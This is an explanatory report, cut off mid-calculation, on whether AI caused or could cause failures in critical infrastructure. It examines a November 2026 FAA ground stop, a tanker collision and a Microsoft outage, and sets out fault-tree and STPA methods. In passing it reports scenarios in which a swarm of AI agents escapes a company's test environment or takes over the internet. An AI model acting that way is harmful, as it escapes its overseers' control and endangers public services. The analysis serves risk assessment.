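# How plausible are AI-caused disasters in aviation, shipping, communications and food supply?

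## What people fear, and the terms needed to judge it

Aviation, shipping, communications and the food supply are critical infrastructure, meaning services whose loss would quickly endanger lives or the economy. All four depend on software, and a growing share of that software is artificial intelligence (AI). When several services fail in the same week, people may well ask whether AI was the cause. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) describes such a week in November 2026, when Microsoft's office services, US air traffic control, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and Apple's iCloud all had failures within days of one another. "Is this a cyberattack?" asked one stranded traveller in the Los Angeles Times' *Is everything just broken?* (2026). The officials and companies that gave a cause named more ordinary ones, such as overloaded old equipment and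 a botched update.

Some people had already concluded that AI was the cause. In a newsletter post, *The Airports Went Dark*, Coleman (2026) blamed it for some of the outages in a string going back to July. He added "I cannot prove it" and pointed out that nobody could disprove it either, because the companies hold the logs. He has a point about the logs. But a claim that no evidence could count against is not much use until somebody specifies which outage, which software, and what the software did. Some warnings from people with much better credentials also need to be made this specific.

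### Warnings of an accident

People were worried about AI accidents more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. In *AI Accidents*, published in July 2021, Arnold and Toner (2021) described a range of "hypothetical but realistic" scenarios in which machine learning systems malfunction. They wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and based their argument on trends already visible in newly deployed AI and in older technologies. The scenarios illustrate a risk and support proposals for reducing it, but they are not forecasts.

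Gartner, a company that sells research and advice to businesses, predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure by 2028 in one of the large economies that make up the G20 (*Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country*, press release, 12 February 2026). The AI would be part of a "cyber-physical system", Gartner's umbrella term for computers that sense and act on the physical world, from factory controllers to drones. In Gartner's example, a misconfigured model for predicting electricity demand classifies normal demand as instability, and the grid's controls cut off whole regions to protect a network that is not in danger.

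That mechanism is believable. The forecast is harder to assess, because Gartner published it without a probability, a method or an earlier case, and kept the fuller analysis for its clients. It also didn't say how long a service must be down, or across how much of a country, for the prediction to come true. Wam Voster, the Gartner analyst quoted in the release, expects the cause to be "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". All of those can bring down systems that don't use AI, so a national outage in 2027 caused by a misplaced decimal would not by itself prove Gartner right. The remedies Gartner recommends include an override that only authorised operators can reach, a simulated copy of the system for testing changes, and monitoring that can undo a bad change. These would also help systems without AI, so they would be worth having even if the prediction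 fails.

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, predicts an AI disaster because companies are rushing products to market. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) reports two examples he gave of what could go wrong, a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. He told the Guardian, in remarks repeated by Futurism, that "a similar moment is a real risk for AI", referring to the loss of the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned while landing in New Jersey in 1937. Wooldridge gave the Royal Society's Faraday Prize Lecture, an honour for science communication, on 18 February 2026. Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026) says he stressed that the talk was not a critique of AI.

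The comparison is mainly about reputation. The Hindenburg fire killed 36 people, fewer than many airliner crashes since, but Wooldridge says it destroyed the world's interest in airships. An AI accident could have a similar effect if it were public and shocking, even if it were not especially large.

His reasoning also fits one of his examples better than the other. Wooldridge points out that today's systems learn from probabilities and can swing from highly accurate answers to invented ones, which is a fair description of language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. A deadly vehicle update would be roughly that kind of failure. A breach of airline systems sounds more like an attacker using AI successfully, and unreliable AI would, if anything, make the attack harder. A breach might not bring down a plane either, because an airline can lose its booking and crew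 systems while all its aircraft are safely parked. Wooldridge gives an expert's judgement about the technology and the market, but he doesn't estimate how likely either event is.

### Warnings of an attack

Executives at the AI companies expect trouble sooner, and mostly from hackers. Axios' *The Big One* (2026), for which reporters questioned seven former senior officials and security experts in February, describes how AI could turn manageable intrusions into large crises just by making existing hacking tools faster and letting attackers use them on a larger scale. By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others had signed an open letter telling organisations that they had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. Hospitals and water treatment plants were among the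 likely targets.

The most specific claim came in October, when Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the political backlash after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the event would most likely be a cyberattack that shuts off financial services, internet connections or even power and water. It might start when a criminal finds a new use for a public model, or when a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escapes from a company's test environment. Many insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months, or by October 2027 at the latest.

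The insiders' view deserves some weight because they see models before the public does and probably hear of misuse that never reaches the news. But Curi doesn't name them or say how many there are, how likely a "major event" is, or what would count as one. The insiders are also interested parties. According to Curi, much of the planning consists of educating members of Congress, and the companies want to shape the laws that would follow a catastrophe. Anthropic declined to comment, and OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company runs exercises on many scenarios and that these are "not treated as inevitable".

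Security professionals disagree among themselves. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Greg Notch, the technology chief of the security firm Expel, called that "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. Expel sells protection against hackers and is unlikely to lose business from public alarm, so his remark is slightly stronger evidence than the same remark from a rival AI company would be.

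Curi cites a real case in which a hacker from China allegedly used AI tools, some running on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. The case is decent evidence that one person with AI can break into a bank. Shutting down a country's payments, the larger harm people fear, is a different task, and the theft does not show that one person with AI could do it.

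### What the polls measure

The public is also worried, but it is less clear what about. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of US adults surveyed from 17 to 23 February said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". Most of the rest were unsure.

An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October came closer to this report's subject. It asked members of Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, a standing panel of US households, to rate potential risks from the growth of AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

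After the November outages, YouGov interviewed 1,623 US citizens from 20 to 23 November (tables in The Economist/YouGov, 2026). YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) gives the main result in its title. It also reports that 65% of respondents were worried about major cyberattacks on computer systems in the US, with 27% of all respondents "very" worried and 38% "somewhat" worried.

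None of these results is about AI crashing a plane, sinking a ship, cutting off phones or spoiling food. The two YouGov results cover outages and cyberattacks in general, with or without AI. The 73% in the ABC poll measures fear of hacking, and people with that fear may be thinking mainly of their bank accounts.

### AI, automation and the size of the harm

Much of the confusion comes from using "AI" for anything a computer does by itself. In this report, AI means software that learned its behaviour from data, including language models and the agents built on them. Automation is the wider term for any machinery or software that acts without a person. Most automation follows fixed rules and is not AI. For example, a ship's ordinary autopilot holds a heading by applying a formula that an engineer wrote.

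The difference matters most after something has gone wrong. With fixed-rule software, an investigator can often find the faulty rule and reproduce the fault by feeding in the same inputs. Learned software has no such rule, because training shapes its behavior by adjusting millions or billions of numbers. Developers learn how it behaves largely by trying it on examples, which is why Gartner's Voster worries that even they cannot always predict the effect of a small change in its settings. The two kinds of software therefore fail differently and need different tests, though this does not make learned software more dangerous. The word "automated" in a news report could refer to either kind, so it is not evidence of AI.

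A second distinction is between a disruption, which causes delays and financial losses, and a disaster, which kills or injures many people or cuts them off from something they need to live. The halt to US departures on 13 November led to about 5,000 cancelled flights, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026), but every aircraft was accounted for, so it was a disruption. A disruption can become a disaster if it lasts long enough, as when a town goes without running water for several days instead of an hour. The public warnings are vaguest about this distinction. "Shut down" in Gartner's prediction and "major event" in the insiders' could each mean a few hours of disruption or a disaster.

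### Five ways AI can be involved

Saying that AI "caused" a failure can mean at least five things, which will be called routes of involvement.

1. AI controls the equipment. In Gartner's imagined blackout, a model's mistaken reading of demand cuts off the power with no person deciding.
2. AI advises a person, who then acts. A traffic-planning tool suggests holding flights on the ground, and a manager agrees.
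3. AI wrote or changed the software. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam described one version to TechRadar: an automated change that goes out without enough review and breaks something.
4. An attacker used AI. The alleged theft from the South Korean banks belongs here.
5. AI found a flaw, and the hurried repair did the damage. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, passes on a report that experts blame most of the November failures on repairs of this kind.

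The fifth route is the easiest to misreport in a headline, because the software that breaks may contain no AI. The immediate cause is a faulty patch, a kind of failure that IT departments have always had. AI contributes by finding so many flaws so quickly that people skip testing the patches. Gunter Ollmann of the security firm Cobalt told TechRadar that only months earlier, teams would have taken longer to test updates and introduced them gradually. Still, the "most" in Mathis's account goes further than the organisations' own explanations. Of the five causes TechRadar lists, only the one given by the National Security Agency mentions security patches.

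A single failure can also involve several routes at once. An attacker's AI might find a flaw in software that another AI wrote.

### Where AI advises and where it controls

The harm a system's mistake can do depends heavily on its authority, meaning what it can do to the physical world without a person's approval. Most AI in aviation has little authority. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is introducing a tool called SMART, which combines data on weather, flight paths and traffic flow. According to Carr, in *Could the FAA's AI Rollout be Connected to the National Ground Stop?*, FAA specialists review that data and make recommendations to the agency's command centre, so SMART only advises the people who make the decisions. An advisory tool can gain control in practice if busy staff approve whatever appears on the screen. An airliner's autopilot has a great deal of authority,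 but it is conventional automation rather than AI.

Shipping looks much the same. Learned software suggests routes that save fuel and picks out other vessels in camera images, and an officer on the bridge decides what to do. A few vessels, many of them experimental, let such software steer.

Communications networks give AI more direct control, since some operators let machine-learning software adjust radio settings or switch equipment into power-saving modes without human approval. In food supply, AI's control tends to be narrow. A camera-guided sorting machine rejects bad potatoes on its own, but supermarket sales forecasts usually feed into orders that staff can change. The controllers that keep meat cold mostly follow fixed rules, so AI is more likely to affect them through an attacker who uses it to gain access.

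## Checking whether AI caused an accident that has already happened

On Friday 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped departures at every US airport, a tanker hit a cruise ship in New Orleans, and Microsoft was still repairing email and office services that had failed the day before. Commentators soon linked AI to the ground stop and the Microsoft outage. Asking the same questions in the same order about each incident helps to check whether they were right.

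1. What happened when? The timeline should include changes to the system in the weeks before.
2. Which component failed first? Passengers see a cancelled flight, but the fault may have begun hundreds of miles away.
3. Did any AI have authority over that component?
4. Did AI come in by one of the other four routes of involvement, such as writing the software or helping an attacker?
5. Who is giving the explanation, and what do they stand to lose?
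6. How confident is the answer, and what evidence would change it?

AI comes up only at the third question because someone who starts by suspecting an AI system will usually find that it did something shortly beforehand, whether or not that helped cause the accident.

### How the ground stop began

The trouble started on 21 October, when a technician tried and failed to install a new network device at a radio communications site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He worked for L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network. The device was meant to translate between the network's old copper lines and its new fibre-optic ones. He returned on 13 November. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the main fibre line had a fault the technician didn't know about, which kept the device from configuring itself properly. FedScoop's *Improper configuration,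 installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes Bedford as saying, "He ultimately forced it through." By Bedford's account, signals then flooded a backup copper line and spread through the network.

The old equipment was getting about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. That is only 200 to 250 a second, which a modern web server could easily handle, but it made radar and radio signals unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Controllers used the radar feeds and radio frequencies that still worked to land the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air. AVweb's *Nationwide Ground Stop Amid ATC Communications Problems* reported that the order to stop departures took effect at about 3:54 p.m. Eastern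 time. The FAA lifted it at 8:15 p.m. Accounts that say the stop lasted nearly five hours seem to count from about 3:30, when the technical problem began.

L3Harris ended the flood by blocking traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where the company had replaced a router three weeks earlier. This is probably the best piece of evidence about the cause, because it worked like an experiment. The network settled down once those two sites were cut off, so whatever started the flood was at those sites or passed through them.

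Estimates of the damage vary because they count different things. *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026) reports that the flight-tracking site FlightAware had counted about 4,000 US cancellations by 7 p.m. that Friday. A later FlightAware count was 9,132. The FAA counted about 12,462 for the day, including 9,082 at major airlines. Since FlightAware's total is so close to the FAA's figure for major airlines, smaller operators may account for most of the gap. A Reuters total of more than 18,000, which Travel Noire (2026) repeats, covers three days. The FAA cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of the day's cancellations, so even the FAA's count overstates the effect of the network failure.

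### Who says what about the router

The companies disagree about why the device behaved as it did. L3Harris said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible, that a recent change from copper to fibre had made the problem worse, and that it had asked the manufacturer, Juniper Networks, to modify the software. Juniper's owner, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), said the next day that it had received no such request.

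HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, also disputes that the device is a router. According to AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*, he called it a "Circuit to Packet platform" and said it had run exactly as L3Harris configured it, with an unnecessary multicasting feature switched on. Multicasting sends one message to many receivers at once, which could plausibly start a flood of traffic. Bedford blamed an improper configuration and a bad installation, based on a preliminary analysis that the FAA was still evaluating.

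WPXI's *FAA leader to face Congress* reports that, according to officials, L3Harris had installed these Juniper devices at least 68 times before without trouble, and the technician was experienced. That record suggests a local cause, such as the faulty fibre. However, the misbehaving device in Amarillo fits better with a setting or design flaw that many of the devices share than with a purely local cause. The FAA apparently took that possibility seriously, because it had the suspect function switched off on about 60 other devices.

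All of these explanations describe an ordinary failure, one caused by worn parts, human error, bad maintenance, weather or conventional software, with no AI involved. The companies are fighting over who pays and who keeps the contract.

### Whether AI had a part in the ground stop

The FAA extended SMART, its new AI tool for recommending flight routes, to all 22 regional centres on 10 November, three days before the ground stop. TMZ's *FAA Rolled Out New A.I. Traffic Tool Days Before Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) said the timing was "raising some eyebrows" but that no evidence linked the tool to the ground stop. NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* reported that officials and Air Space Intelligence, the company that makes the tool, denied a connection.

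Those denials are weak evidence by themselves, since the project costs $875 million and everyone who issued one had a reason to protect it. The timeline is stronger evidence, because the El Dorado installation first went wrong nearly three weeks before SMART went nationwide. SMART also has no known authority over the telecommunications equipment, and if SMART had caused the flood, blocking two remote sites should not have stopped it.

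SMART is still worth examining. In October, House Democrats had asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to look into whether the tool could invent safety-critical information or interfere with controllers' decisions. The ground stop is not evidence for or against either possibility.

The other routes of involvement are quicker to check, though one of them stays open:

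- **Advice to a person.** No published account has the technician consulting an AI tool. The decision to stop flights was Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy's, Bedford told the subcommittee.
- **Written or changed software.** Nobody has published who or what wrote the device's software and configuration.
- **An attack.** The FAA says it has found no evidence of one.
- **A hurried repair.** This was a very late upgrade. The Cisco routers that L3Harris was replacing dated from 2001, and the FAA should have had them replaced in 2006, according to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026).

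Nearly everyone speaking about the failure has money at stake. L3Harris gets roughly $1 billion from the FAA to maintain the network, and its shares fell 3.3% on the Monday after the failure, while HPE's fell 4.5%. Duffy wants a new network that L3Harris does not own, and after the ground stop he nearly doubled his funding request to $50 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). He therefore has a reason to call the equipment ancient. President Trump openly described Congress's new willingness to pay as a silver lining.

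The case against SMART is weaker because L3Harris and HPE would both benefit if the public blamed an AI tool that neither of them makes, yet neither has pointed to it in weeks of attacking each other's accounts. L3Harris might not want to embarrass a large customer, but it had little goodwill left to protect, because Duffy was already pushing on national television to replace the company.

The chance that SMART or any other AI set off the flood by controlling the equipment is probably less than one in 100. The chance that AI wrote some part of the software or configuration that mattered is higher, perhaps one in ten, mainly because so little is public. Evidence that would raise these estimates includes traffic logs in which the flood begins before the technician's change, a record of an automated tool writing the configuration, and an admission that the technician was following a chatbot's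 instructions.

Access to the logs is in dispute. On 2 December Duffy asked for an independent investigation of how L3Harris manages the network and told senators that the company had not handed over the logs he wanted. L3Harris replied that FAA officials had been able to see them at its headquarters since 14 November.

### The tanker in New Orleans

Much less is known about the collision, although it was the only one of the day's failures known to have sent anyone to hospital. According to Israel National News, the Atlantic Asphalt, a tanker about 160 metres long, was on the Mississippi with a crew of 19 and a local pilot when its steering failed at about 12:26 p.m. The rudder stuck to starboard and the ship veered towards the east bank. Two minutes later it hit the American Heritage, a river cruise ship docked with 140 passengers and 50 crew aboard. The cruise ship capsized in 22 minutes.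 Boston 25 News' *Officials say a tanker's steering failed* (2026) reported that nobody died but 32 people went to hospital, including two police officers who had fallen into the river.

In this case the procedure stops at the second question. The steering system failed first, but a rudder can jam because of a faulty hydraulic valve, a lost power supply, a bad control signal or a software fault. "It could be many different things," said Bart Barnum, an investigator for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Until his team finds the part that failed, nobody can say whether AI had authority over it.

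Steering gear normally contains no software that learns, and ships with a pilot aboard on a busy river normally have a person at the helm. The chance that AI was involved is therefore perhaps one or two in 100. An NTSB finding that the tanker had an experimental steering system, or that somebody had recently changed its control software, would be a good reason to raise that estimate.

The NTSB expected to publish a preliminary report within about 30 days, but it had not appeared by 5 December. The final report could take 18 to 24 months. A comparable case suggests that the wait is worthwhile, because investigators found a fault that no outsider could have identified in the first week. In March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power and steering and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six workers. Marbella, in *NTSB*, reports that about 20 months later investigators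 told the board that a loose signal wire had led to the first of the ship's two power failures.

### Microsoft's outage

Microsoft has published a fairly detailed account of its outage, but AI is still harder to rule out as a cause of the outage than of the ground stop. Microsoft first said on 14 November that a problem from an earlier network upgrade had surfaced after a recent change, the Los Angeles Times reported. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) summarises the preliminary post-incident report that followed.

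In July, Microsoft introduced a defect into its gateway servers, which pass traffic between parts of its network. Nobody noticed until November, when a routine switchover in Teams, Microsoft's meeting and messaging service, sent extra traffic through the affected gateway. About 14% of server capacity was already unavailable for an unrelated reason. As servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the remaining ones, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. The outage also took down Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, but Copilot did not cause it.

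Microsoft said that the outage had nothing to do with cyber activity or with "AI / agents". If that is true, no agent took the servers down. But the statement doesn't clearly rule out that an engineer used AI to write the faulty code in July, or that the July change was a repair for a flaw that AI had found. Associated Press reporters write in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) that Microsoft did not specify what the fix was for and that a press contact had nothing further to share immediately. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so it would be reluctant to announce that one of them had cut off its customers' email.

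Programmers at large software companies use AI routinely, so an outsider has no good reason to put the chance that AI helped write the July code much below 50%. Even if it did, that wouldn't show that AI caused the outage, because programmers were writing defects that stayed hidden for months long before they had AI. AI authorship would matter if a human programmer would probably have avoided this mistake, or if reviewers had checked the code less carefully because there was so much of it. In March, Orosz (2026) reported in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* that sloppy software and outages were increasing as more engineers used agents every day. That makes the suspicion reasonable in general, but it isn't evidence about this defect.

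### The theories that spread

Officials gave little information at first, so stranded passengers guessed at the cause. One at LaGuardia told the Hindustan Times that everyone around him was whispering about a massive cyberattack. The novelist Stephen King posted, presumably as a joke, that aliens had landed and the government was covering it up to prevent a panic. Some UFO enthusiasts were discussing similar ideas seriously.

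Two earlier cases made a contractor's mistake and a cable fault a more likely cause than an attack, though an attack was a reasonable first suspicion. People also feared an attack in January 2023, when the FAA last stopped departures nationwide. The Hill's *FAA identifies contractor involved in outage that cause nationwide ground stop* reported that contractors had accidentally deleted files while synchronising a database with its backup. In September 2025, failures in a telecommunications service caused a five-hour stop at the two main Dallas airports. The FAA said then that L3Harris had not made sure the backups worked, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*.

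The most official-sounding support for the AI theory came from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin. He told the Fox News host Sean Hannity that he had asked "one guy in the tech industry", whom he didn't name, what could be causing the outages. The man believed it was "SI", short for superintelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. He thought AI programs write code and repair themselves faster than older systems can cope with, and that each repair changes something else, like a change order when building a house. "That kind of makes sense to me," Mullin said. This account comes from Comic Sands, a site that is openly hostile to the administration but quotes him at length.

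So Mullin was passing on one anonymous person's guess. The man didn't name an outage or a program, and Mullin didn't claim to have checked the theory. It can still be tested, because it involves a recognisable route, in which AI changes the software. A program that rewrites code normally leaves a record of its changes, so each affected company could look for a change made just before its failure. The theory already looks wrong for the ground stop, because a person at the El Dorado site forced the change through.

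Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argued more broadly on 17 November that AI appears to be partly responsible for the run of failures (*Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting*, 2026). He was writing after the ground stop had helped to strand him in Newark for almost 48 hours. He suggests three mechanisms: inexperienced people produce vulnerable code by "vibe coding" (letting AI write a program they don't fully understand), AI agents with free access to the internet do damage, and criminals and governments use AI to carry out attacks.

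All three are real problems, but Marcus doesn't tie any of them to a particular outage. He treats Mullin's remark as an official finally admitting the truth, but it is a second-hand guess and far too weak to support that reading. He also cites an attack that reportedly compromised the websites of 178 organisations, but gives no evidence that the attackers used AI. To his credit, he says that an Amtrak failure on his original list turned out to be a separate issue, and that nobody really knows how much of the trouble is due to malice and how much to incompetence.

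His claim can be checked against the causes that the organisations and officials gave, most of which are in the Associated Press's round-up.

| Failure | Stated cause | What is known about AI |
|---|---|---|
| US ground stop | Bad installation of a network device | No sign of it; author of the configuration not public |
| Microsoft | Defect in a network fix from July | Company rules out "AI / agents"; author and purpose of the fix not public |
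| United Airlines | No specific cause in the round-up | Nothing either way |
| JPMorgan Chase | Software bug that affected internal hardware | Author of the code not public |
| Apple | Internal update | Author of the update not public |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance; a senior official says security patching | AI helped find the flaws behind the patches |

The NSA outage is the best support for Marcus's headline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed it on patches for PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, so if Clayton is right, AI was indirectly responsible for one of the six incidents. Obsolete's *Will AI Break the Internet?* (2026) makes this argument about hurried repairs, which Marcus leaves out. There is little evidence yet that AI was partly responsible for the other five.

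### Two opposite errors

One error is to blame AI because many things failed at once. Random events bunch together more than most people expect. Suppose that newsworthy outages happen independently, at an average of one a week. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent events, then gives a chance of about 0.4% that any particular week will have five or more, so such a week should happen about once every five years. If the average is two outages a week, it should happen two or three times a year. Nobody has measured the true rate, so these figures are only illustrative.

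News coverage makes clusters of failures look bigger. After a national ground stop, reporters look for other failures, and sign-in trouble at the hotel chain Marriott ends up in the same article as the grounded flights.

Outages can also have a common cause, such as a patch that thousands of organisations install in the same week, so a cluster of outages is a good reason to look for one. But a cluster isn't evidence for AI over any other common cause, and the ground stop and the Microsoft outage seem to have had nothing in common except the date.

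The opposite error is to rule out AI as soon as an official mentions a cable. Early accounts are often wrong in the details. Duffy first said all 22 regional centres had communications problems, but the FAA later put the number at 17. On 14 November Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", while investigators were still trying to identify the defective equipment. His statement was probably accurate, but a day after the failure it mostly reflected how little anyone had examined. His December testimony deserves more weight because it describes a sequence of events that others can check against the logs.

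Naming a piece of hardware also leaves a question unanswered. Routers and gateway servers run software, and somebody or something wrote it.

### What investigators can see

Investigators can usually reconstruct what a machine did. Network logs show where and when a flood of messages began. A device's configuration file shows which features were on, so investigators should be able to determine whether L3Harris enabled the multicasting that HPE complains about. A voyage data recorder stores a ship's course and the sounds on its bridge. The Atlantic Asphalt's recorder captured the whistle, the radio warnings and the orders to drop anchor. But the NTSB will probably have to examine the steering gear to learn why the rudder stuck.

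Investigators will find it much harder to tell whether AI wrote the code or the configuration. A configuration file looks the same whether an engineer typed it or pasted it from a chatbot. Software companies keep a history of who changed each line, but programmers who accept an AI's suggestion often save it under their own name. Some coding agents label their changes, and the companies that provide AI tools may keep logs of users' requests. Investigators need to think of requesting those records while they still exist, and need the power to get them.

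Investigators' power to obtain evidence varies a great deal. The NTSB can demand evidence about the tanker, and Congress can question the FAA and its contractors. No comparable agency routinely investigates a failed email service, so the public depends on what Microsoft decides to publish. Hanna and Muldowney, in *Why is Everything Breaking?*, think outsiders will probably never find out whether AI-written code caused the private companies' outages, because admitting it would make those companies' AI spending and layoffs harder to justify. Both are prominent critics of the AI industry, yet they put more blame on technical debt, meaning shortcuts in old code that nobody has had time to fix, and on companies cutting the people who understood that code.

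AI's role in an accident sometimes becomes public. In *Remember how I warned you a year ago*, Marcus cites a Financial Times report that Amazon had held an engineering meeting after "AI-related outages". Amazon's engineers evidently had enough information to link the outages to AI, and the newspaper found out about the meeting.

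## Turning a fear into a scenario that can be tested

Unlike a real accident, one that hasn't happened yet has no logs to investigate, so someone who fears it has to write down the sequence of events that would lead to it. "AI will crash planes" is not specific enough to test because it leaves out that sequence.

Terrorism insurance offers a good model of the detail required. A US government programme asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb went off at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday in September 2023, at a named street corner in Atlanta. The bomb contained 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and the wind blew from the south-west. These details let an insurer look up which of its customers were downwind of the imaginary blast. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that teams write equally detailed scenarios for AI. They think this would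 temper both complacency and overreaction. But a detailed story feels more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Their proposal partly deals with this by having one group write the stories and another estimate the probabilities.

### The failure chain

A claim that AI will cause physical harm has five links. An imaginary airliner can illustrate them.

1. The output is wrong. The aircraft is 300 feet up, approaching a runway at dusk. Software that learned to judge height from camera images puts it at 600 feet and commands a steeper descent.
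2. The software has authority. Its command moves the control surfaces without a pilot's approval.
3. Every safeguard fails. A monitor that compares the estimate with a radio altimeter raises no alarm, and neither pilot overrides the command.
4. Time runs out. At 1,800 feet a minute, the aircraft reaches the ground in ten seconds.
5. People come to harm. The aircraft hits the ground short of the runway.

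When the fear is written this way, both sides can check it. Engineers can test the software on thousands of dusk images, read the design documents to see whether it can move the controls, and use a flight simulator to see what pilots do with ten seconds' warning. A sceptic has to say which step would not happen. For the FAA's SMART tool, the obvious answer is the second, since the tool only makes recommendations.

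Precedents help separate what could happen from what is merely conceivable. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that writes hazard scenarios based on NASA's collection of voluntary incident reports. It scores a scenario's plausibility by how many combinations of its causes have led to the same outcome at least once. The score does not depend on how often they did so, so a plausible scenario can still be extremely improbable. Precedent is also a weaker guide for new technology, because software that nobody has used yet has no incident reports.

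### Fault trees and STPA

Fault tree analysis, which came out of US aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s, works backwards from an accident. The analyst writes the accident at the top of a page, asks what could directly cause it, and then asks the same about each cause. An AND junction means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR junction means one is enough. In the airliner example, the crash sits above an AND junction because it requires a harmful command, a silent monitor and pilots who don't step in. The monitor's silence sits above an OR junction because the monitor may have broken down or may be using the same bad data as the software it checks.

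*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), written for NASA, gives a "No Miracles Rule" that is useful in arguments about AI. An analyst may not assume that a lucky breakdown will stop an accident. But if a part would stop the accident by working normally, the analyst has to find a fault that defeats it. A story about an AI disaster breaks this rule if it leaves out the alarm, the backup and the crew without explaining why they didn't prevent the disaster.

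Fault trees contain only the faults that the analyst considers realistic. They usually omit harmful things that people might do on their own initiative, because the list would be endless. If the analyst enters one fault in two branches under different names by mistake, the computer treats it as two separate faults and makes the accident look much less likely than it is.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that lead to them, such as two aircraft flying too close together. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, both people and machines, with the commands each can give and the feedback each receives. Next they ask how each command could be unsafe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013)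 lists four ways: the command is missing when the system needs it, it does harm when given, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long. Finally, they look for what could cause any of these.

STPA is good at anticipating accidents like the crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 in Warsaw in September 1993. The software used the weight on the main landing gear and the speed of the wheels to judge whether the aircraft had landed. In a crosswind, one side touched down first, and the wheels slid on the wet runway. The software therefore held back reverse thrust for nine seconds, until the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. Thomas (2018) points out that the software, which was ordinary automation, worked exactly as designed. A fault tree made up of broken parts would leave this accident out. An analyst could add the landing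 logic as a cause, but only after suspecting it, whereas STPA requires somebody to ask what happens if reverse thrust comes too late.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found everything that fault trees and other older methods found, and more. But they are promoting their own method, and the best comparison in Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) covered only one fertiliser plant and didn't involve fault trees. It compared STPA with HAZOP, a method in which a team works through possible deviations such as "no flow". The HAZOP team made 436 recommendations but missed a valve problem that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Impressively, the STPA team anticipated the problem with less than half the people and half the time, and without knowing about the fire.

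STPA does not estimate probabilities. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls keep a system within safe limits, not by probability. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers that learn by trial and error, describes it as a worst-case analysis. A long list of STPA scenarios is therefore no evidence that any of them will happen soon. Fault trees can provide probabilities, and they show which faults contribute most to the total.

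### Why independence matters more than the number of safeguards

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the airliner's software gives a harmful command once in 10,000 hours, an independent monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of these commands, and the pilots miss 1 in 10 of those that get past the monitor. The accident rate is then

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 100 million per hour.

Now suppose that 5% of the harmful commands come from a fault that also defeats the monitor, perhaps because both depend on the same iced-up sensor. The monitor misses all of that 5% and 1 in 1,000 of the other 95%, which comes to 5.095% of the total. The rate becomes

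1/10,000 × 0.05095 × 1/10 = about 5 in 10 million per hour,

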